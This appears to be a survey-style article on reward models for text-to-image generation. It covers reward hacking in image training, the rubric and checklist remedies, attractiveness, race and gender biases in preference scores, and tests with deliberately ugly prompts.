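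HPSv3 was probably trained on other collections too, since the 1.5 million figure exceeds the 1.17 million comparisons in Ma and colleagues' own dataset.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the image people preferred. The averages over four test sets are from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They overstate the HPS models' accuracy, because some test pairs come from the same collections as those models' training data. The last column, from *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), shows accuracy on MMRB2, a benchmark in which experts compared the output of recent, stronger generators. All four models do much worse on it, and ImageReward is barely better than guessing. Developers now use such scores to train generators of about this quality, for which the scores are least reliable.

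### Janus-Pro with three different rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator from DeepSeek, separately on three rewards. HPSv2 represented human preference. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave a high score when it found the objects named in the prompt. An alignment scorer, a language model fine-tuned to read images, scored whether the picture matched the prompt as a whole. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but with HPSv2 as the reward, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

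Each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it. Training with HPSv2 raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for the requested objects and their arrangement. Training with the detector or the alignment scorer lowered aesthetic scores. PickScore, which was not part of any reward, did not rise steadily in any run.

Training with HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colour, while training with the detector or the alignment scorer led to simple, object-centred scenes. This is unsurprising for the detector, which doesn't reward backgrounds and can find a large, isolated object more easily than one half hidden in a crowd. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made training steadier, but the colours were still too strong.

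HPSv2's raters may have liked slightly stronger colour, as people did in the studies described earlier, and the generator then added colour well beyond anything they saw. The saturation therefore need not mean that the raters had unusual tastes.

Structural flaws appeared with every reward, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Unlike the saturated colour, these flaws are unlikely to have appealed to raters, so the problem is probably that the rewards barely penalise them.

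### ArtifactReward and the 202-pair test

To check this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. A reward model gets one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
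| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Alignment scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPSv2's result is consistent with guessing. The LAION predictor scored the flawed picture higher in 118 pairs, and guessing would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The predictor may be responding to something that accompanies the flaws, such as richer colour. The detector was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where its two scores differed, but it tied on most pairs because an object with a flaw, such as a chair with a bent leg, still counts as that object. For a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPSv2 gave 0.336 to the flawed picture and 0.329 to the clean one, while the detector and the alignment scorer each gave both pictures the same score.

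ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, whether an image contains artefacts, and turns the answer into a score:

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

An automatic procedure reworded the question put to the model without changing the model's weights. Starting from a plain question about unrealistic artefacts, it collected the images that the model got wrong, had a language model propose better wordings, and kept those that best separated flawed images from clean ones. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, odd placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The procedure used about 200 labelled examples. If the 202 test pairs overlap with them, the 0.80 figure is somewhat too high.

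Adding ArtifactReward to training is a stronger check. The table shows realism scores for two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the pictures.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
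| Alignment scorer | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Every row improves with ArtifactReward. Without it, HPSv2 made the small generator's pictures more realistic but the large generator's less realistic. The small generator evidently had enough room for improvement that even a flawed reward helped it.

For the large generator trained on HPSv2, adding ArtifactReward improved realism but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.653 to 0.582, still above the 0.553 before training. Hong and colleagues attribute such losses to less exaggerated colour. Since GPT-4o gives both ratings, it may also rate strong colour more highly than people do.

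### Added people and changes of style

Liu and colleagues noticed two other patterns when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for longer. Generators of this type compose a picture in a compressed form, called latent space, and convert it to pixels at the end. Their reward model, trained on roughly 800,000 of the HPSv3 comparisons, scores the compressed form directly, which cut peak memory use in one training set-up by about half.

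PickScore, used only as an outside check, rose along with the reward at first but later levelled off or fell. By step 780 the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and it drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt did not ask for a realistic picture.

Kao and colleagues saw a similar addition when they trained the same generator on HPSv3. When they prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball after 500 training steps, it added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. They also write that standard image reward models tend to overvalue bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and human-centred framing. They base this on general observation of their training runs rather than a measurement of each cue.

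Training on HPSv3 reduced control over style. On UniGenBench++, which tests how well a generator follows prompts, the style score fell from 87.6 to 81.2 for short prompts and from 91.7 to 82.7 for long ones. This is consistent with the generator moving towards a single look.

The two reward models that led to added people have very different architectures, but they share much of their training data and both trained the same generator, so the data are a likelier source than the architecture. Images with people may have won more of the comparisons, and a liking for attractive faces could add to the effect. Raters may well prefer a street scene with someone in it. But a user who asks for a hat behind a snowball has not asked for a cook, so the preference fails the transfer test when a reward model applies it to every prompt.

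Other generators can instead drift towards photorealism. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on a mixture of rewards. They examined 205 prompts on which the trained version did worse than the original. For some prompts, it had replaced a requested illustration style with cinematic photorealism, and for others it had added garbled writing, for example on a napkin.

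### Brightness and detail in inpainting

Shen and colleagues compared reward models on inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of a picture, changing only the reward model between runs. A generator produced 16 versions of each missing region, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. These two became a preference pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred output more probable and the other less probable, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

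Training with HPSv2's choices led to bright light, vivid colour and complex scenes full of detail. PickScore's choices led to dim light, muted colour and simple scenes. Shen and colleagues judged this by looking at examples, so the contrast is less certain than their scores from GPT-4, which rated the finished pictures on two benchmarks:

| Reward used to pick the pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
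|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Average ranking of nine rewards | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

Training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vivid pictures garish, but it improved FLUX.1 Fill's, which had been plain. The same bias towards vivid images can therefore match popular taste with one generator and overshoot it with another. A developer who tested HPSv2 only on FLUX.1 Fill would have missed the problem.

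Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, presented at a 2025 computer-vision conference, reach a different conclusion about detail. They argue that reward models built on CLIP or BLIP give lower scores to richly detailed pictures. CLIP's score measures how closely an image and a text correspond, and they approximate it as

score ≈ shared / √(text × image)

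where "shared" is the information that the image and prompt have in common, "text" is all the information in the prompt, and "image" is all the information in the picture. For example, suppose the prompt contains 10 units, of which the picture expresses 8. With 2 units of extra detail, the picture scores 8/√(10 × 10), or 0.80. With 12 extra units it scores 8/√(10 × 20), or 0.57, although it matches the prompt just as well.

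In one test, a language model added detail to short prompts, and new pictures generated from the richer prompts were scored against the original short ones. The average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward's from 0.955 to 0.914. HPSv2 and PickScore hardly changed, from 0.277 to 0.276 and from 22.03 to 22.01. In another test, HPSv2 scored the detailed picture above an ordinary one in 72% of pairs and PickScore did so in 75%, compared with 53% for CLIP. The detailed pictures in those pairs came from newer generators, so their general quality may have outweighed a penalty for detail. Even so, fine-tuning on human choices seems to have removed most of CLIP's penalty for detail from HPSv2 and PickScore.

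Ba and colleagues also assumed that the detailed picture was better instead of asking people to vote. Their scorer chose the detailed picture every time, but it could have done so by recognising the newer generators. On pairs that people had judged, it agreed with them 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore. A study with ten annotators gives better support for their view. The annotators preferred pictures from a generator trained on one of the new scores to those from the untrained generator in 71% of comparisons, and to those from a PickScore-trained generator in 62%. People seem to like some added detail, at least from a generator whose pictures are sparse.

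### Why the cues differ

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the inpainting study, traces the opposite preferences of HPSv2 and PickScore to systematic differences in their training data. Both models build on CLIP, so the kind of network alone cannot explain why one favours bright pictures and the other dim ones.

The results also depend on what the reward can detect. An object detector does not distinguish a rich background from an empty one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that works in latent space can miss flaws that appear only in the finished pixels.

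The outcome also depends on the generator. Under a KL penalty, training multiplies the probability of each picture by a factor that depends on its reward, so it mainly amplifies tendencies the generator already has. If a generator never produces anime-style pictures, a small bonus for anime will have little effect. This could explain why one generator drifted towards illustration and another towards photographs, though their rewards also differed.

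Training the reward model on more votes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ban and colleagues used about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where users compare the output of anonymous models. They randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images by up to 5%, so that the reward model would rely less on small differences in these properties. When combined with checklists written for each prompt, a reward model trained on 10,000 votes produced a generator that beat the untrained FLUX.2-dev in 53.7% of comparisons, and using all the votes raised this to 64.2%. But when the best reward model was the only reward, the generator won 50.7% of comparisons and drifted towards generic embellishment.

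### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

The KL penalty is the oldest remedy. Liu and colleagues report that it delays reward hacking, as do limits on the size of each update and continued training on ordinary images, but they do not say by how much. Kao and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, and their generator trained on HPSv3 still added a person to the picture of the hat. The penalty slows the drift without changing its direction, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' experiments on text, where it worked like stopping training early.

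### Averaging several rewards

Averaging tries to correct the direction. Suppose that reward model k scores a picture as

quality + s + bₖ

where s is a bias that all the models share and bₖ is the model's own. If the individual biases are independent and equally large, averaging nine models reduces their typical size to a third. HPSv2's liking for bright pictures and PickScore's for dim ones may cancel almost completely. The shared bias s stays exactly as it was.

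Shen and colleagues averaged rankings instead of scores, which avoids relying on each model's own scale. In every column of the inpainting table, the average comes second to the best of the three single rewards shown. Its advantage is that a developer doesn't need to know in advance whether a generator is too vivid or too plain. It also held up best when they increased the number of training pairs. With HPSv2 alone, more pairs kept raising the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor, while GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. This suggests that several of the reward models share a bias, which averaging them would not remove. Yuan and colleagues report that the original average still led to reward hacking, and propose a version that calibrates the reward models against one another.

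Averaging rewards can also fail. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with an existing method that adds up PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP's own score, with extra rewards for object counts and legible text in some stages. The trained generator beat the untrained one in only 29.0% of comparisons, compared with 46.1% when PickScore was the only reward. The staged schedule may be partly responsible, but CLIP's score is a doubtful reward for a strong generator. When Ba and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on CLIP's score alone, the generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt describes, fell from 0.69 to 0.13.

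### Learned rubrics

A rubric replaces the single score with written criteria. Kao and colleagues started with 256 preference pairs and had a language model explain why people had preferred one picture in each. It turned the explanations into general rules, and a vision-language model estimated the probability that a picture satisfied each rule. The reward is

r = w₁P₁(yes) + w₂P₂(yes) + … + w₂₀P₂₀(yes)

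The researchers fitted the rules' weights to the human choices with logistic regression and dropped rules that did not help. Then they looked for pairs that the remaining rules ranked wrongly, wrote new rules for those, and repeated this for ten rounds. The result is still a Bradley–Terry model, but a person can read its 20 features, so a developer could delete one such as "the colours are vivid" if it appeared.

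Before reward training, the generator scored 61.0 on short UniGenBench++ prompts. Training on HPSv3 lowered this to 58.8. Training on rubrics learned from the same kind of data raised it to 62.7, and the style score rose to 90.0 instead of falling. AutoRule, an earlier method that weights its rules equally, reached 62.1, so most of this advantage does not depend on the learned weights. The judge that applies the rules is also a newer model than the one behind HPSv3, which could explain part of the gain.

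People also favoured the rubric-trained generator. Thirty annotators chose among four pictures for each of 20 prompts, and it received 44.8% of the votes, where chance would give 25%. The reported margin of error of about four points treats all 600 votes as independent, but they cover only 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. Scoring each picture takes 20 separate checks and about 3,400 times as much computation as a CLIP-based score.

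### Checklists and comparison with the untrained generator

Ban and colleagues combined a preference reward with checks written for each prompt. A language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and another model answers them for every generated picture. The table shows the share of comparisons each version won against the untrained FLUX.2-dev, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

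| Reward | Using Arena's reward model (%) | Using PickScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference and checklist of requested content | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| The same, with a check for unrequested content | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Merger of the last two generators | 66.0 | 62.6 |

The checklist alone was a poor reward, with a win rate of 36.6%. Training on it washed out detail and removed requested scenery, much as Janus-Pro's pictures became simple under the detector. Combining it with the preference reward created another cue. When a prompt asked for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator added a solid wooden horse, which makes it easier to answer "yes" to a question about toys.

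The check for unrequested content counters such additions. Ban and colleagues apply it only where the user wants the prompt followed strictly, because an open prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for added details. Applying it to every prompt flattened backgrounds and lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%.

The vetoes target the garbled writing and the drift towards photographs. A single picture is enough to detect garbled writing. To detect the drift, a judge compares the picture with one that the untrained generator made for the same prompt, in both orders, and decides whether the new one is more photographic. This happens only when the prompt conflicts with a photographic style. If z is the preference score relative to the average picture, then

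z becomes min(z, 0) when a check finds a fault, and stays the same otherwise

A faulty picture with a score of +1.5 drops to 0, one with −0.8 keeps its score, and a clean picture gets no bonus. Leaving out the bonus matters. When Ban and colleagues added points for passing the checks, the win rate was 52.6%, because the generator could then earn points by satisfying the detectors.

The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, and the differences of about one point are within chance for 1,000 prompts. The experiment used both vetoes together, so it does not isolate the effect of the comparison with the untrained generator. The generators trained with and without vetoes often failed on different prompts. Only 92 prompts were clear losses for both, out of 204 without vetoes and 234 with them. Averaging weights, like averaging rewards, works when the mistakes differ, and averaging the weights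 of these two generators gave the best result, most clearly with PickScore.

Human votes support the overall recipe. On Arena's public leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1190 with the checklists and to 1202 after the merger. The 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original model, though the last 12 points are within the margin of error. Most of the researchers work for the company that runs Arena, and the reward model was trained on votes from the same site. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the generator now suits Arena's users, but weaker evidence that it suits people with other tastes.

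## Attractive faces in image preference data and reward models

People tend to credit good-looking people with other virtues, such as intelligence and kindness. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect. Mannering and colleagues tested whether it also leads raters to mistake a better-looking face for a better picture. They then looked for the same preference in leaderboards, reward models and generators.

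### A ranking task with hidden photographs

Each of the 47 participants ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, but participants believed that all four were machine-made. Some participants were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". After ranking, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

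An attractive machine-made face that a participant ranks above a plain one may also have fewer flaws, such as misshapen irises. Real photographs contain no generation errors, so Mannering and colleagues looked only at the two photographs in each set and subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked one from that of the higher-ranked one. They averaged these differences for each participant, so one person's 20 rankings counted as a single observation.

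Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006). The association was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), but that test was one-sided, so it checked only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, so the evidence that the instruction affects the bias is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. Participants also tended to rank trustworthy faces higher, but not familiar ones, so the bias does not look like the typicality bias found in text.

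The fidelity result is the clearer case of a spurious cue, because someone who ranks an attractive face first when asked about fidelity is using the face as a proxy for the quality of the picture. Attractiveness is a relevant criterion when the question is about aesthetic preference.

The photographs could still differ in lighting, make-up or the photographer's skill, and attractive celebrities may have had better portraits taken. None of the photographs carried the collection's "blurry" label, but this rules out only the most obvious difference. The p-values also do not show how large the bias was. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so they may have rated a face more highly because they had just put it first.

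*Too beautiful to be fake* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, used the opposite order. 145 people rated 109 photographs for attractiveness and other qualities, then were told that about half were machine-made and asked which ones. All were real, but participants judged 44% of them fake. Among faces of the sex they were attracted to, men were more likely to judge attractive faces real, while women were more likely to judge both the most and the least attractive faces real. Attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation in the answers, although Mannering and colleagues describe the relationship as strong. The experiment shows that the association does not depend on rating attractiveness last, but it measured whether people thought photographs were real, not which pictures they preferred.

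### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards for image generators turn people's choices into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. A lead of d points predicts a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate contests between a team of real faces and a team of machine-made ones. In one selection of faces, the machine-made ones were much more attractive (an average rating of 67.9 against 34.1). In the other, the real faces were somewhat more attractive (63.5 against 53.7). The table shows how far the more attractive team led after 10,000 simulated runs.

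| Instruction to participants | Lead of attractive machine-made faces | Lead of attractive real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| Both combined | 124 | 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons, and a lead of 12 to winning 52%. The gap in attractiveness was 33.8 points in the first selection and only 9.8 in the second, so the two selections are not symmetrical. A straight line through the two combined results would give the machine-made faces a lead of about 19 points at equal attractiveness. Two results are weak evidence for a line, but they suggest that participants did not find the photographs noticeably better as pictures. If so, there was little difference in fidelity for attractiveness to outweigh. Mannering and colleagues argue that the photographs were more realistic, and an automatic detector's results supported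 this in 87 of the 100 sets, but a detector may pick up traces that people miss.

The ratings also determined which faces joined each team. If ranking a face highly led participants to call it attractive, choosing attractive faces would partly mean choosing faces that had already won. The published margin of error, under one point, accounts only for the random order of the matches, not the choice of 47 people.

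Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as showing a possible weakness of leaderboards, not as measuring an actual one. Real leaderboards include many prompts without faces. Suppose a generator wins 67% of comparisons between faces because its faces are more attractive, and half of all other comparisons. If a tenth of the prompts ask for faces, it wins 51.7% of comparisons overall, a lead of about 12 Elo points. That could change the order of closely ranked generators but would not put a poor one at the top.

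### The 16,000 edited faces

Mannering and colleagues tested reward models on edited versions of 100 CelebA-HQ faces. They changed one attribute at a time with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can encode a picture, shift the encoding along a learned direction and decode the result. With 40 attributes and four random edit strengths for each, they made 16,000 images, all captioned "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly each reward model's score correlated with the strength of the "attractive" edit. MPS is a reward model trained on several kinds of preference, and HPSv2.1 is a later version of HPSv2.

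| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Position among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

HPSv2.1 and PickScore both start from CLIP, but attractiveness was not among CLIP's five strongest correlations. The two models probably learned to prefer attractive faces when developers trained them on human choices.

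These edits do not isolate attractiveness. The "attractive" direction comes from labels on celebrity photographs, where attractiveness correlates with youth, slimness and make-up, so moving a face in that direction can change all of them. PickScore's next strongest correlations were with youth (0.56) and an oval face (0.55), while HPSv2.1's was with chubbiness (−0.58). Edits in one direction may also produce cleaner pictures than edits in the other, if the autoencoder saw more faces of that kind in training.

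Real photographs avoid the second problem. Mannering and colleagues tested HPSv3 on them because it is the only one of the five with photographs in its training data. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness both in CelebA-HQ and in SCUT-FBP5500, a separate collection of faces with beauty ratings. A correlation of that size accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. They also fitted a regression that drops weaker predictors as a penalty rises. Attractiveness stayed in until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. Photographs still differ in lighting and styling, so neither test isolates attractiveness, but the two have different weaknesses.

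The correlations also depended on the prompt. When the prompt was a language model's caption describing the picture, most of the correlations weakened, and ImageReward's disappeared.

### Raters' instructions and ImageReward's weaker bias

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its raters were told to rank images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. PickScore's raters chose the image they personally preferred, and the instructions for the HPS datasets mention personal aesthetic appeal. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) lists "visual attractiveness" among the things that may influence its raters.

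The full instructions weaken this contrast. Under the annotation guide in *ImageReward* (2023), a picture gets the top fidelity score if it has no errors and is "beautiful and coordinated". The paper's definition of fidelity also includes being aesthetically pleasing. ImageReward's raters therefore had to consider beauty too, although most of the guide's examples of low fidelity are plain errors, such as a unicorn with several horns.

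Other differences could explain ImageReward's weaker bias. Before ranking the pictures, its raters scored each one for match to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and noted faults such as malformed bodies, which may have drawn their attention to flaws. ImageReward is also built on BLIP rather than CLIP. HPSv2.1 is a doubtful example of the opposite case because its training data are unpublished.

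Selecting training pairs by rater agreement may strengthen a bias that raters share. From the comparisons they commissioned, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter removes noise and individual tastes, but if nearly everyone favours the more attractive face, pairs decided by attractiveness will pass it easily.

### From score to generated face

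Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator on PickScore. Over three passes through the training data, both generators' faces became more attractive on average, as measured by a separate model the researchers had trained on beauty ratings. The smaller generator's faces also became younger and more feminine, and many non-white faces became white.

They also used ReNO, which leaves the image generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from, step by step, to raise the reward score of the finished picture. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward model raised the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase for SDXL-Turbo was smaller, from 0.49 to 0.69. In a separate run of 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female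 and 3 from female to male, according to a classifier.

These runs provide better causal evidence than the correlations, because raising the score changed the faces. They do not prove that HPSv2.1 responds to attractiveness itself, since smoother skin, brighter light or fewer distortions could raise both the reward and the predicted attractiveness.

### Race and gender in reward scores

In April 2026, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined the race and gender of the people shown. They used three collections of counterfactual image sets, in which the same scene or pose appears with people of different races and genders. For each prompt they fitted

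score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

after putting all scores on a common scale. If a reward model ignored race and gender, the last three coefficients would be close to zero.

The largest gender gaps were for prompts that named an occupation. In the collection of plain faces, occupations made up an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps. For a given job, reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that more often holds it in the United States. The exceptions all favored men, who also scored higher for a number of jobs held mainly by women. The gaps were smaller in pictures that showed a uniform or workplace. When a picture showed only a face, the models seem to have used gender as evidence of whether it matched the prompt.

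HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. A model that simply associated White people with praise would have reversed its ranking for such prompts. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture matches the prompt, did rank pictures of White people much lower for negative prompts.

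Abdel Magid and colleagues then used ReNO to test whether these gaps would change the people in generated images. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor, then optimised the picture with the same prompt. The table shows how many people a classifier labelled White after optimisation. The last row shows the results for a control reward that depends only on fine detail in the image and has no training data.

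| Reward | Asian at start (%) | Black at start (%) | Latino at start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 |
| Fine detail only | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 |

The control is needed because these generators rarely produce a Black doctor from such a prompt, so almost any disturbance might push the picture back towards their usual output. Optimising for HPS or ImageReward had a much larger effect than the control, while optimising for PickScore or the LAION predictor mostly did not. Optimising to lower the HPS score turned 16.2% of White people in the images Black, compared with 0.2% when optimising to raise it.

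Lighting may explain part of the change. The classifier compares each picture with average CLIP features for photographs of people who reported their own race. Training on HPSv2 tends to brighten images, and a brighter picture of the same person might be closer to the White average. Abdel Magid and colleagues rejected skin tone as a measure because it was too sensitive to lighting, and CLIP features may also be somewhat sensitive to it.

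Optimising PickScore raised the share of full-body pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures in their counterfactual sets sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or background as well as in race or gender. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result on race. HPSv2.0 scored White people lowest, though by a small margin, in images from the generator FLUX that showed people of seven ethnic groups in 42 everyday activities. The two teams used different images and prompts, and the source of the images can matter a lot. Xu found that the LAION predictor's preference for darker skin disappeared with real photographs.

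Cai and colleagues found that two versions of the same reward model differed on gender. They also used each reward to tune a video generator, then counted men and women in videos whose prompts did not specify gender. The table shows their gender index converted to the share of men.

| Reward used for tuning | Score for men minus score for women (standard deviations) | Men in the videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
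| None | – | 90 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69 |

HPSv2.1's preference for women is consistent with the shift from male to female faces that Mannering and colleagues saw. It is less clear where these preferences come from. Raters favoured men in 18 of 26 activities in HPSv2.0's training data, and women in 11 of 18 in PickScore's. Chance alone would produce splits at least that uneven about 8% and 48% of the time, respectively.

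### Changing the question or correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose one remedy for data collection and another for existing reward models. The first is to ask raters about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference. This costs nothing extra for a new dataset, but it only reduces the bias. It also loses information that developers may want, because raters who judge only fidelity have no reason to reward better composition. Asking about fidelity and beauty separately would keep both judgements but take longer. The extra time might also reduce bias, since slower participants showed less of it, although that relationship was not statistically significant.

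The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

where S is the original score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness. The fitting procedure chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise

(S − adjusted score)² + λ × I(A; adjusted score)

averaged over the images. The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. In the second, I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing a face's attractiveness reveals nothing about its score, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

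For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, fitting the correction on 1,000 images reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 on another 9,000. Across four reward models and five generators, the original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, and after correction none exceeded 0.11. The drop for HPSv3 implies that the correction subtracts about a quarter of a standard deviation of score for each standard deviation of attractiveness. The new scores would then correlate at 0.97 with the old ones, so most rankings would barely change.

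The correction can also remove score differences that reflect real differences in quality. Badly drawn eyes make a face less attractive and a picture worse, but the formula restores some of the points the picture should have lost. The correction also needs an attractiveness predictor, which reflects the tastes of the people who rated its training photographs and which someone could misuse to rank real people. The predictor matched the labels on 81% of held-out CelebA photographs. Because the same predictor is used both to make the correction and to measure its success, the drop to 0.09 does not show how much bias human judges would still find.

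A developer would have to switch the correction off for prompts that ask for an attractive face, and refit it for each generator. Mannering and colleagues did not train a generator on the adjusted score. Such training would change the faces, so a correction fitted at the start might no longer be accurate for them, and the generator could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

Cai and colleagues tried a correction through the training data instead. They built 2.94 million pairs in which a man and a woman of the same ethnicity do the same thing, always labelled the woman's picture the winner, and added ordinary preference pairs. Tuning the video generator on the resulting reward model lowered the share of men from 90% to 65%. They avoided a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing imbalance. Under the KL formula, a reward that ignored gender would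 leave the imbalance as it was, so reducing it required a reward that favoured women.

The size of that push is hard to choose in advance. The new reward model favoured women by 0.74 standard deviations, over seven times as much as HPSv2.1, yet HPSv2.1 reduced the share of men slightly further. A developer would have to tune the generator and count the men and women in its videos to find out whether the correction was too weak or too strong.

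## How image rewards score pictures that are meant to be ugly

Most people prefer a sharp, bright, cheerful picture to a blurred, dull or gloomy one, so a reward model that favours sharpness and brightness will usually rank pictures as they do. Ordinary prompts therefore don't show whether the model has learned when people want these qualities or rewards them every time. Prompts that ask for blur, clutter or a bleak mood do show this.

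Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, tested reward models and image generators on requests for deliberately ugly pictures. They were thinking of satire, experimental art and anti-war pictures, which are often ugly on purpose. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*.

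### Captions rewritten to ask for bad pictures

The test has six steps:

1. Take one of 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.
2. Pick two to four of 12 visual dimensions at random, such as clarity, brightness, richness of content or emotion. The dimensions come from VisionReward, a reward model whose guide for raters describes what a bad picture looks like on each one.
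3. Have a language model rewrite the caption to ask for the bad version.
4. Generate one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one.
5. Ask Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which picture fits the rewritten prompt better, and drop ties.
6. Score both pictures with a reward model, using the rewritten prompt for both.

The reward model counts as correct if it gives the higher score to the picture that Qwen3-VL chose. To check Qwen3-VL's choices, Guo and colleagues had 18 people judge 40 examples. With ties removed, Qwen3-VL matched the participants' averaged answers 92.3% of the time. The researchers left out examples that might upset people, so the check does not cover the bleakest pictures.

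| Model | Trained on human preferences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 96.5 |
| CLIP | no | 91.3 |
| PickScore | yes | 85.1 |
| HPS (first version) | yes | 83.5 |
| ImageReward | yes | 76.2 |
| MPS | yes | 70.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 56.5 |
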